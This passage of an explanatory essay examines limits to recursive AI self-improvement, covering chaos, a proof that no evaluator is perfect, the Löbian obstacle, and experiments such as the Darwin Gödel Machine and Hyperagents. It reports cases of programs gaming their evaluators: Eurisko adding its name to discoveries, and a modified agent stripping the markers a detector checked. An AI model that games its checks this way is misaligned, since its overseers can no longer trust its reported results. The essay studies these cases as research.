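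But 1.5 milliseconds is nearly three million clock cycles, so each part of such a machine would have to do a lot of work before any signal could arrive from the far side. The faster a computer runs, the more independently its parts have to work. In Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, about ten centimetres across, each bit could flip around ten billion times while a signal crossed from one side to the other. A very fast self-improving system might therefore behave less like one mind than like a large organisation, with the usual problems of keeping its branches in agreement.

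### Chaos and the machine's own foresight

Vinge considered the ability to simulate the world before acting the great advantage of thought over natural selection, and a machine with more computing power could simulate more of it. But simulation cannot predict some systems, however powerful the computer. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) demonstrates this with a simplified pinball table on which a ball bounces without friction between three round posts, which are 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres apart.

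Two balls that approach a post on parallel paths, a tiny distance apart, strike it at slightly different angles because the post is curved. The bounce doubles this difference, so the paths spread apart on the way to the next post. If L is the distance between posts and R is their radius, the gap grows by a factor of at least 2L/R per bounce, which is 5 on this table.

Suppose someone knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After twelve bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a post, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Knowing the starting position more precisely wouldn't help, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means the velocity would then be less certain, which would spoil the prediction after a similar number of bounces.

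Better instruments extend the prediction only a little. A camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre makes about three bounces predictable, and an instrument a million times more precise adds only about nine. After that, neither a person nor a superintelligent machine could predict the ball's position, even in principle. These estimates are optimistic, because they leave out errors in the ball's velocity and every imperfection of a real table.

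Heninger wrote the article for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that some important facts about the future are out of reach even for arbitrarily high intelligence. Its *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) extends this to people, since some of what happens in human brains also seems to be chaotic. It describes a kind of story in which an AI makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, which starts a long chain of events that the AI planned. If brains and conversations amplify small differences in anything like the way pinball posts do, nobody could plan such a chain. Whether they do is uncertain, because nobody has worked out a figure for conversations the way Heninger did for pinball.

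A reply titled *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that humans plan successfully in a world where chaotic systems are common, even though good plans need predictions. The general argument from chaos would wrongly rule this out. A machine can also control what it cannot predict. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

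Heninger largely agrees. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the chaotic parts of the table. The two sides disagree about how much of the world can be controlled this way, and neither has measured it. The modest claim that remains is that a machine of any ability will need to watch what happens and correct its course. It will also need real experiments to understand chaotic systems, which is one reason simulation cannot replace all testing.

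Chaos prevents exact predictions of single cases, but often still allows predictions of averages. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next summer, but we can safely predict that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, a machine could be confident of its plan's result even if it couldn't foresee the details.

### Why no evaluator can be perfect

Logic limits how well a self-improving machine can decide which changes to keep. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, published in October 2026, Moser, Frolov and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence consider an automatic evaluator that compares a proposed program with the current one and always finishes with a verdict, accept or reject. They prove that no such evaluator can accept every improvement and reject every other change across all possible programs.

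In the proof, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise, it scores 0.

1. Suppose that a perfect evaluator exists, and call it V. Let the current program, p, be one that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate program, q, that begins by running V to find out whether V would accept q as a replacement for p.
3. Have q act against the verdict. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1.
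4. If V accepts q, then q scores 0, which is no better than p. V has accepted a change that is not an improvement.
5. If V rejects q, then q scores 1, which is better than p. V has missed a gain.

V always finishes, so q does too, which leaves only these two cases. V fails in both, so the perfect evaluator cannot exist.

Step 2 requires q to contain a complete description of itself. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that this is always possible, and programmers have written short programs that print their own code. The result holds for any score, not only the odd one used here, as long as the score depends only on what a program does and at least one program can score higher than another.

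Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. The theorem covers whether a program will ever output 1, but not whether it has more than a thousand lines, which is a fact about its text and easy to check. A method that could always tell whether a program will output 1 could also tell whether any given program stops. One could silence the program's own output, add an instruction to output 1 at the very end, and test whether the modified program ever outputs 1. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no method can always tell whether a program stops, so no method can always tell whether a program will output 1.

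Once the current program is fixed, "better than the current program" is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their basic theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add a specific candidate program that defeats the evaluator by using it. This resembles an AI system learning what its grader rewards and aiming for that instead of good work.

They also show that an easier task is impossible. Instead of judging every candidate, an engineer may only need a program that finds one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one. Suppose the list consists of endless copies of p and one special candidate, which outputs 0 if the search program picks it and 1 if not. If the search program picks the special candidate, that candidate is not an improvement. Otherwise the special candidate is an improvement, and the search program has missed it by returning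 a copy of p or nothing. Giving the search program the code that generates the proposals does not help.

Randomness does not help either. If an evaluator tosses coins and gives the right answer at least two times in three, another program can work through every possible sequence of tosses and return the more frequent answer. That program would be a perfect evaluator that uses no randomness, and the theorem rules out such an evaluator. Hiding the evaluator's code helps more, because a proposer needs the code to build the candidate that defeats it. But that candidate still exists, and a proposer that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict them.

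### Whether human reviewers escape

Moser and colleagues exempt evaluators that consult a person, because a person is not a computable procedure in their sense. But if a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does, then a reviewer with a deadline is also a procedure that always finishes, and some candidate would defeat her too. Nobody could build that candidate now, since it would need an accurate simulation of the reviewer. Like an evaluator with hidden code, she is therefore harder to exploit but still fallible.

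People also have no general method for answering the questions that computers cannot. A beginner could write a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. The program will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. A reviewer who had to approve every program that stops, and no others, would not know whether to approve this one.

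A human reviewer can still help, for example by knowing what the designers wanted or by providing evidence from outside the tests. The theorem implies only that adding a reviewer does not turn an imperfect check into a guarantee.

### What bounded tests recover, and what they miss

In practice, engineers put a time limit on every test and consider a limited number of proposals. Moser and colleagues show that these limits restore both guarantees for a narrower score, which counts only answers produced within T steps. Suppose there are B proposals, each with its own time limit for being generated. A search program can then run them all and return the first candidate that scores higher than the current program. It never returns a false improvement, and it finds a real one if the list contains any.

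The trick that defeated V fails here because the candidate would have to run the whole search inside itself to act against the verdict. The search runs candidates for up to T steps each, so it takes more than T steps in total. The candidate therefore runs out of time before it can output anything and scores 0. The limits can also vary from case to case, provided the search program can calculate them in advance.

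These results apply only to the score under the time limit, which can differ from what the designers care about. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises that score but lowers the score the program would get with unlimited time. For example, suppose a program is tested on ten tasks with a limit of one hour per task. The original version solves all ten but needs more than an hour for each, so its test score is 0. Each new version solves one more task within the hour but can no longer solve another at all.

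| Version | Solved within an hour (test score) | Solved, but too slowly to count | Not solved | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Every one of these updates meets the evaluator's standard, and the example involves no deception, yet the program ends up solving half as many tasks as before. Whether this is a real loss depends on how useful slow answers are. They are useless to a chess program playing against a clock, so the test score is the right measure there, but in a search for new medicines a correct answer after a week would be far better than none.

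The proposed remedy is to repeat the evaluation occasionally with a much longer limit, which would reveal the lost answers. It is an open question how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these checks. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) worries that bugs could build up in a related way. A bug that does no immediate harm is hard to detect, so later versions inherit it, much as animals inherit mildly harmful mutations. Enough of these bugs could cause a breakdown or distort the machine's judgement of its next version.

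Another way out is to give up one of the two guarantees. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) rewrites its own code only when it has found a proof that the change will increase its expected reward. If its proof system is sound, it never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones. For instance, to show that a candidate beats p under the simple score used above, the machine would have to prove that p will never output 1, and no sound proof system can prove this for every program for which it is true. The machine may still be able to prove an endless series of improvements, so the restriction does not set a highest level that it could reach.

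### Why a machine may be unable to trust its successor

Proof is difficult for a different reason when the successor will make its own decisions. Suppose a machine acts only if it can prove that the action serves its goal, and it could build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. The machine cannot check the successor's future actions one by one. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why, using the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. The machine therefore has to approve the successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

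A self-improving machine would need a general argument that its successor will serve its goal. The argument would be that the successor will do only what it has proved to serve the goal, and that whatever it proves is true, so everything it does will serve the goal. Researchers use arguments of this form to study "tiling" agents, which approve successors similar to themselves, as one tile follows another. The successor's actions appear in these arguments only in phrases such as "for every action the successor takes".

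The middle step of the argument fails because it requires the machine to prove that everything its own logic can prove is true. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, makes this impossible for any consistent system of logic that includes basic arithmetic. According to the theorem, if such a system can prove "if S has a proof in this system, then S is true" for some statement S, it can already prove S. A system that could prove that conditional for every S could therefore prove every statement, including that 1 equals 2. So even a machine whose logic is sound cannot prove that it is sound, and cannot approve a successor that depends on that logic, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

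One partial solution is to give the successor a weaker logic. A stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is sound, so the machine can trust a successor that can prove less. But that successor's own successor must be weaker still, and the sequence ends after some number of generations. A designer can make that number very large, but the machine still loses some of its power to reason every time it improves. In a 2013 draft on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found technical ways of avoiding the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

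Too much trust in a successor creates another problem, the procrastination paradox. In one example, a machine has to press a button at some point and is satisfied once it can prove that the button will be pressed. If it fully trusts its successor, it can leave the job to the successor, which can leave it to the next one, and so on, so the button never gets pressed. Yampolskiy describes a version in which the machine keeps putting off a useful change to its own code because making the change later looks just as good. That version seems easy to fix, since any small penalty for waiting would make changing the code now the better choice.

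Others have replaced certainty with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system that assigns probabilities to statements can describe its own probabilities to within an arbitrarily small error. A system that assigns only true or false cannot do the same for its own assignments. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. In a precise sense, it also comes to treat its own later estimates as reliable. The procedure is far too slow to use, but it shows that a reasoner can have good reason to trust its future self without proving that its own reasoning is sound.

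This is also roughly how people manage. They hire colleagues without proof that they will do well, and evolution produced better brains without proving anything. Today's AI developers choose between versions by testing them, so the Löbian obstacle does not hold them back. It matters most for a common hope about safety, that the first machine could guarantee its goals would survive every later redesign. Löb's theorem stands in the way of the strongest form of that guarantee, which requires a proof at each step and no loss of reasoning power. A machine that relied on good evidence instead could keep improving, with some risk that its goals would change.

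### Arguments for an absolute ceiling

Imperfect evaluators and unprovable trust do not set a maximum level of ability, though some of the other arguments in Yampolskiy's survey would if they worked. A few tasks clearly have a maximum. Computers have solved checkers, for example, and no machine could improve on perfect play. For ability in general, it isn't obvious what a maximum would mean, because there is no single scale. Yampolskiy asks how to compare two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker.

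In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues formally that whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, depends on the mix of tasks, the measure of success and the resources allowed. A tiny shift in the mix can change the answer. Majumdar also uses an argument like Rice's to conclude that no program, including the system itself, can certify AGI correctly in every case. Majumdar infers that plans for recursive self-improvement make no sense if they rely on the machine certifying its own generality. That seems right, but a machine could avoid the problem by improving at particular tasks, perhaps for a long time, without ever certifying that it was general.

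One of Yampolskiy's arguments is meant to show that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. If a program that cannot solve a problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the argument goes, the rewriting was part of how it solved the problem. The program was therefore able to solve the problem from the start, which contradicts the assumption. The mistake is to treat what a program could do after changing as something it can do now, and the same reasoning would imply that a child who cannot read could never learn to.

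Another worry is self-knowledge. A squirrel cannot understand how its own brain works, and Yampolskiy suggests that a machine might likewise be too complicated to understand itself, perhaps increasingly so as it improves. It would also need all its memory to hold a model of itself, leaving no space for the results. Kleene's theorem answers part of this, since a program can contain its own full description. In general the program still can't work out all its decisions before it makes them, but a designer rarely needs such a complete prediction. Engineers improve aircraft that no single person fully understands, by working on one part at a time and testing the result. It is unknown whether a mind can be improved this way at every level, and the self-knowledge problem is probably the most serious argument for a ceiling.

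Yampolskiy's survey also reports a result by Mahoney about programs that improve themselves without outside input. Anyone who has the first version of such a program can recreate version n by running the process n times, so a full description of version n needs only the first version, the rule for running it and the number n. Writing a number as large as a million takes 20 bits, so after a million generations the program contains at most about 20 bits of information that were not there at the start. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice.

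But information in this sense is different from ability. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but finding that move can take an enormous amount of work. A closed machine could become much better at chess or mathematics by working out the consequences of what it already contains. To discover facts that its starting code does not imply, such as where the nearest copper deposits are, it would need to observe the world.

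If a machine takes in nothing from outside and involves no chance, its first version determines all the later ones. An observer with an exact copy and enough computing power could run the copy and see each later version. Such a machine would be predictable in principle, though it might be unpredictable to anyone without a copy or a fast enough computer. Once the machine starts learning from the world, the observer would also need everything it had taken in, and nobody could know inputs from a chaotic system far in advance.

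## Experiments with programs that modify themselves

### The record before language models

Neither physics nor logic rules out a long series of self-improvements, but for half a century the programs that researchers built to improve themselves soon stopped improving. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, the meeting that gave AI its name, listed self-improvement among its seven topics. According to Hall's review of later work, *Self-improving AI* (2007), programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area their designers had marked out, and people had to program anything new into those with a wider range.

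Hall thought two programs by Douglas Lenat had come closest to self-improvement. AM, from the 1970s, made small changes to pieces of code that represented mathematical ideas, and used rules of thumb to decide which results were interesting enough to keep. Its successor, Eurisko, could also change the rules of thumb. Both worked well at first but then made little further progress. Lenat and John Seely Brown traced much of AM's early success to its programming language, in which a small change to the code for one mathematical idea often produces code for another. Once AM had found the ideas close to its starting point, most small changes produced nonsense.

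Disappointments like these led some researchers to call the idea of an endlessly self-improving machine the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agreed that many programs had hit a limit, but asked whether every possible program must. One argument for a general limit was that chimpanzees learn a great deal but could never build a machine as clever as a chimpanzee, however long they had. Another, from learning theory, was that every learner has to favour some explanations over others. A stronger preference makes learning faster but narrows what the learner can learn, so any useful learner may eventually get stuck.

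Hall replied that science as a whole does not seem to get stuck. One scientist may defend a wrong theory throughout a career, but others start from different assumptions, and eventually somebody's assumptions fit. He concluded that open-ended learning is possible, and that machines would probably need to form a community of research scientists before each improvement could lead to further improvements without limit.

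He also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed branches of AI. This forecast has held up worse than his point about communities, because language models turned out to be very good at programming, and the recent experiments depend on that ability.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is meant to use reasoning alone to avoid getting stuck. It changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. The machine divides its time between its task and a search for proofs about its own code. Its axioms describe its hardware, its program, its surroundings and the reward it should maximise. Before making a change, it must prove that doing so now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search, even allowing for better changes the search might find. Any change it makes is therefore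 the best choice available, judged by its axioms. The same rule covers changes to the proof search, so the design needs no separate machine to improve that search.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable version was not possible until powerful language models arrived. Even then, researchers had to give up the proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a new testing tool to a coding program. A tool that seems sure to help may not, because its effect depends on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool tuned for one setup can confuse the program in another. To prove that the tool helps, the machine would have to work out the model's behaviour from its billions of weights.

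### Testing instead of proof

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a growing collection of coding agents, each a language model with a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. All the agents in a run use the same models with frozen weights, so they differ only in their scaffolds, which are Python programs. Changing a scaffold is itself a coding task, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding will also get better at modifying itself.

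The search starts from one simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats the following steps 80 times.

1. Choose a parent from the archive of earlier agents. High scores and few offspring improve an agent's chances, but every agent has some chance.
2. Analyse the parent's test logs and propose one feature to add.
3. Have the parent write this feature into a copy of its own code, which creates a new agent.
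4. Test the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise, discard it.

The best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a standard set of test problems from real Python projects, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of test tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The score rose more on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, from 14.0% to 38.0%, so part of that gain came from choosing an agent that happened to suit those tasks. The SWE-bench score of 50.0% also comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be too high for the same reason.

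Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (tasks used in the search) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

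In one version of the system, the starting agent wrote every change, so earlier changes could not improve its ability to write later ones. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary trial and error with a capable model, and about 11 points came from agents getting better at making modifications. The archive mattered more, since without it the system gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot.

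This fits Hall's view of science. Only about half of the new agents in the full system could still edit code. A system without an archive has to build on its latest working agent, even if a recent change made it much worse. With an archive, a bad change wastes only one attempt. A change that lowers the score can also prove useful later, and two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that extends this idea by rating whole branches of the family tree.

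Some of the improvements worked with other models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the older Claude model used in the search with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one 59.5%. In the Polyglot search, they had tested agents with OpenAI's o3-mini. When they switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting scaffold scored 35.6% and the improved one 36.8%. They read both results as evidence that the gains carry over between models, but the Polyglot gain is too small to support this.

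### Making the improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turned test logs into an instruction for the next change, and no agent could edit it. The design also depended on the task being coding, because an agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at editing its own code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed both restrictions in *Hyperagents* (March 2026) by combining two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work that the tests measure. The meta agent reads the archive and the earlier results, then rewrites the program, including its own code. The archive, the tests and the language models stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

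They tried the system on coding and two other tasks. In paper review, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the robot task, it had to write a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The goal was to make the robot walk forward during the search and to raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The table gives median test scores from five runs of each self-modifying version, where higher is better.

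| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to the tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution made by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The jump from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, and tossing a coin would have scored about 0.5. Several of the other zeros in the table probably have the same cause. A more useful comparison is with the Darwin Gödel Machine after researchers had adapted it to these tasks by hand. Hyperagents did at least as well without that help, though its lead was not statistically significant. In coding, where the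 older system needed no adaptation, both made similar gains.

A different test gives better evidence that the meta agents had become better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues moved programs from the paper-review and robot runs to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better task agent. The original meta agent made a median gain of zero, while the transferred programs gained 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave almost the same gain, 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. The meta agents had therefore learned something about making improvements that was useful beyond the tasks they had practised on. Because every version had the same number of attempts, this comes close to what Duan and colleagues call effective recursion.

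But the advantage did not keep growing. Zhang and colleagues let the whole program, including the meta agent, keep changing for 200 attempts on the grading task. The transferred programs reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that chance could explain. If each gain in the improver had led to larger gains later, the transferred programs should have pulled further ahead, unless the task left little room for higher scores. Starting from the best existing grading program, the system raised accuracy on the full benchmark only from 0.561 to 0.601. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

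### Why such loops level off

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, September 2026) gives a simple mathematical reason why gains shrink. Suppose a score cannot exceed 1 and a program starts at 0.4. Its future gains can total at most 0.6, so at most twelve rounds can each add 0.05, and the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. The paper's "stationarity" result is that this happens whenever the best score the program could reach stays fixed. A program that gained at least some fixed amount every round would eventually pass any ceiling.

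This is certainly true, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is elementary. The proof applies to a benchmark, where nobody can score above 100%, but a broader ability such as skill at research may have no maximum. Shrinking gains do not prove that there is a ceiling. Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks also made smaller and smaller gains without reaching a maximum.

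Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suspect that even when a model's weights are frozen, rewriting the scaffold can let it make changes it couldn't make before. For example, an agent might write a script that runs one test in isolation, then use it to check repairs that it previously had no way to check. On this view, the weights set a final limit, but the system could still improve in unexpected ways before reaching it. An auditor who looked only for retraining would miss these changes. The researchers assume both that the weights set a final limit and that scaffold changes can extend what the model can do, but they prove neither.

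The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some support to the claim about scaffolds, since its score on SWE-bench more than doubled while the model's weights stayed frozen. But the new scaffolds may only have helped the model reliably solve tasks it could already solve with luck. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment that could test this. They would keep the model fixed, add tools one at a time, and count how many tasks the agent could solve at least once in many tries.

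The researchers' own measurements show that gains level off, but not why. They gave an agent four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems, with two models and three kinds of feedback, for 1,650 runs in all. Each extra round helped less, possibly in part because the problems still unsolved were harder. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved version to the next. It fell in the same way in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools, so the pattern may reflect how software projects usually progress more than any limit of AI.

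The researchers also tested whether extra copies help, since the ability to make copies is an obvious advantage of software over people. If several agents vote on an answer, the majority is right only when fewer than half make the same mistake. The pool had 30 agents, all built on models from one company, and on 23 of the 55 tasks most of them failed. Copies of similar models seem to make the same mistakes, so they may not form the kind of varied community Hall had in mind. A mix of models from different companies might do better, but the experiment did not include one.

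In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann argued that a machine below some level of complexity can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above that level can build machines as complex as itself or more so. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest that self-improvement has a similar threshold. Below it, a system's improvements would remain partial or depend on outside help. To cross it, a system would need introspection, by which they mean the ability to simulate its own operation and use the result to choose changes to itself.

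Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use Kleene's theorem on self-describing programs to construct an introspective program. They then prove that it can modify any part of itself and that, in a precise sense, it is equivalent to a Gödel machine. These results apply to an ideal program. Their claim that today's language models fall below a threshold of complexity rests on a review of other people's experiments. Some of those experiments found that, without outside feedback, models stop improving their own answers after a few rounds or make them worse. Others found that models deteriorate when each generation trains on text written by the one before. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang do not measure the threshold, and nobody has a scale of complexity for doing so.

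These findings have other possible explanations. A model that revises its answer without new information may level off because it cannot tell which version is better. Lasting improvement doesn't always require full introspection, since natural selection has none and produced the human brain. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could read their own scaffolds but not the model's weights, and they still improved. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang make the narrower claim that a system needs introspection to improve every part of itself without outside help. No experiment so far comes close to checking that claim, because all of them relied on tests that people wrote.

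### Research without an automatic score

Most AI research has no predefined measure of success. A researcher has to choose a method, decide what would count as evidence and notice when an idea has failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) directly tested AI agents on this kind of work. The agents did not modify themselves, but a machine that took over AI research would need the same skills.

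The central questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect, without knowing the right answers, that a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Because neither paper was public, an agent could not have looked up the findings or learned them in training.

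For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credits for graphics chips and full access to the web. The six days included an extra day that Kirgis and colleagues allowed after the agents had handed in drafts. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

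The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The human researchers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches. The agents did worse once those ideas ran into difficulty. In the personality study, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other study, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on weak evidence. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the desired kind could work, although it had about 110 hours left.

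Criticism did not get the agents out of these dead ends. They could ask a separate copy of the model to review their drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a different approach. They also lost track of instructions, broke the page limit and spent less than half of their money for model use. Hall had wondered whether a single mind with unlimited time might still become too set in its ways to learn, and something close to that happened here within a week.

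Two research questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement will happen soon. They repeated one study with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using its developer's own scaffold, and saw most of the same failures. That agent found better data, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. The result may not hold for newer models, some of which they plan to test.

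They also tried automated improvement on a small scale. After early trials, they asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to rewrite the agents' scaffold to prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to address the main problems. This is weak evidence about what AI can do, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research.

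### What stayed fixed, and what surprised the designers

Each experiment held most of the system still, and the fixed parts made the results easier to interpret and probably easier to predict.

| Experiment | Model weights | Evaluator | Tasks | Budget | Surprise for the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Frozen | Benchmark tests | SWE-bench or Polyglot | 80 new agents per run | Familiar kinds of feature; one agent defeated a check in a side experiment |
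| Hyperagents | Frozen | Set scores for each task | Coding, paper review, robot rewards, mathematics grading | 50 to 200 new agents per run | Nobody specified the memory or the score tracker, but both are familiar ideas |
| Repeated repairs (Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues) | Frozen | Benchmark tests | 55 software problems | Four rounds per problem | Little, since early trials had already shown that gains fell quickly |
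| Open research questions (Kirgis and colleagues) | Frozen for the agent, which could train other models | Authors of the original papers | Two questions | $3,000 of model use and six days each | Better engineering and more honest reporting than most of the team expected |

Most of the successful changes were ones a human engineer might have tried. The Darwin Gödel Machine learned to edit single passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. Hyperagents began to keep notes on its own progress. According to one note, the most accurate version so far was too harsh on research papers, another was better balanced but less accurate, and the next step was to combine their strengths. The designers could have guessed that features like these would help, but could not have known which would appear or in what order.

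The clearest surprises came from programs that fooled their evaluators. One rule that Eurisko wrote quickly earned almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Something similar happened in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. One modified agent scored well by removing the markers the detector looked for, without fixing the fault. The proof that no evaluator is perfect guarantees only that some program can fool any given test, but in both these cases an ordinary search found one.

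Kirgis and colleagues recorded forecasts before their main runs, so their study is also a small test of prediction. Twelve members of the team gave a median probability of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. But nine of the eleven who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't fix. Seven of eleven expected them to pick out flattering results, but a review of the logs found no significant cheating. Overall, the team predicted the outcome fairly well, but were much worse at predicting how the agents would behave along the way.

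Repeated runs show how much of the outcome was luck. Three runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Someone who had seen two of the runs could have forecast the third score quite well without knowing which changes the agents would make. Without its archive, Hyperagents was much less consistent. Its median score in paper review was zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran up to 0.560, so some runs must have worked fairly well. An archive therefore seems to make the final score both higher and easier to forecast. The main experiments kept the archive and the tests outside the agents' control, so nobody knows whether the scores would stay as consistent if a system could rewrite those too.

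## Whether AI is speeding up AI research, and what holds it back

Programs that could rewrite only their scaffolds soon levelled off, but AI companies now use their current models to help train whole new ones, so each generation could speed up work on the next. But research tends to get harder as people use up the easy discoveries. Progress will keep accelerating only if AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

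### The simplest model of the loop

A short calculation makes this comparison exact. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do, and better algorithms raise it. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research and always run on the same chips. The amount of research they do per month then rises in proportion to software efficiency, and the time efficiency takes to double can be calculated in four steps.

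1. For efficiency to double once, total research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). With r = 0.5, for example, it must quadruple.
2. The total grows by the same factor every time, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last.
3. After each doubling, the AI systems do twice as much research per month.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

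With r = 2 this comes to about 0.71, so the gains arrive faster and faster. With r = 0.5 it comes to 2, so they slow down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 3.3 years |
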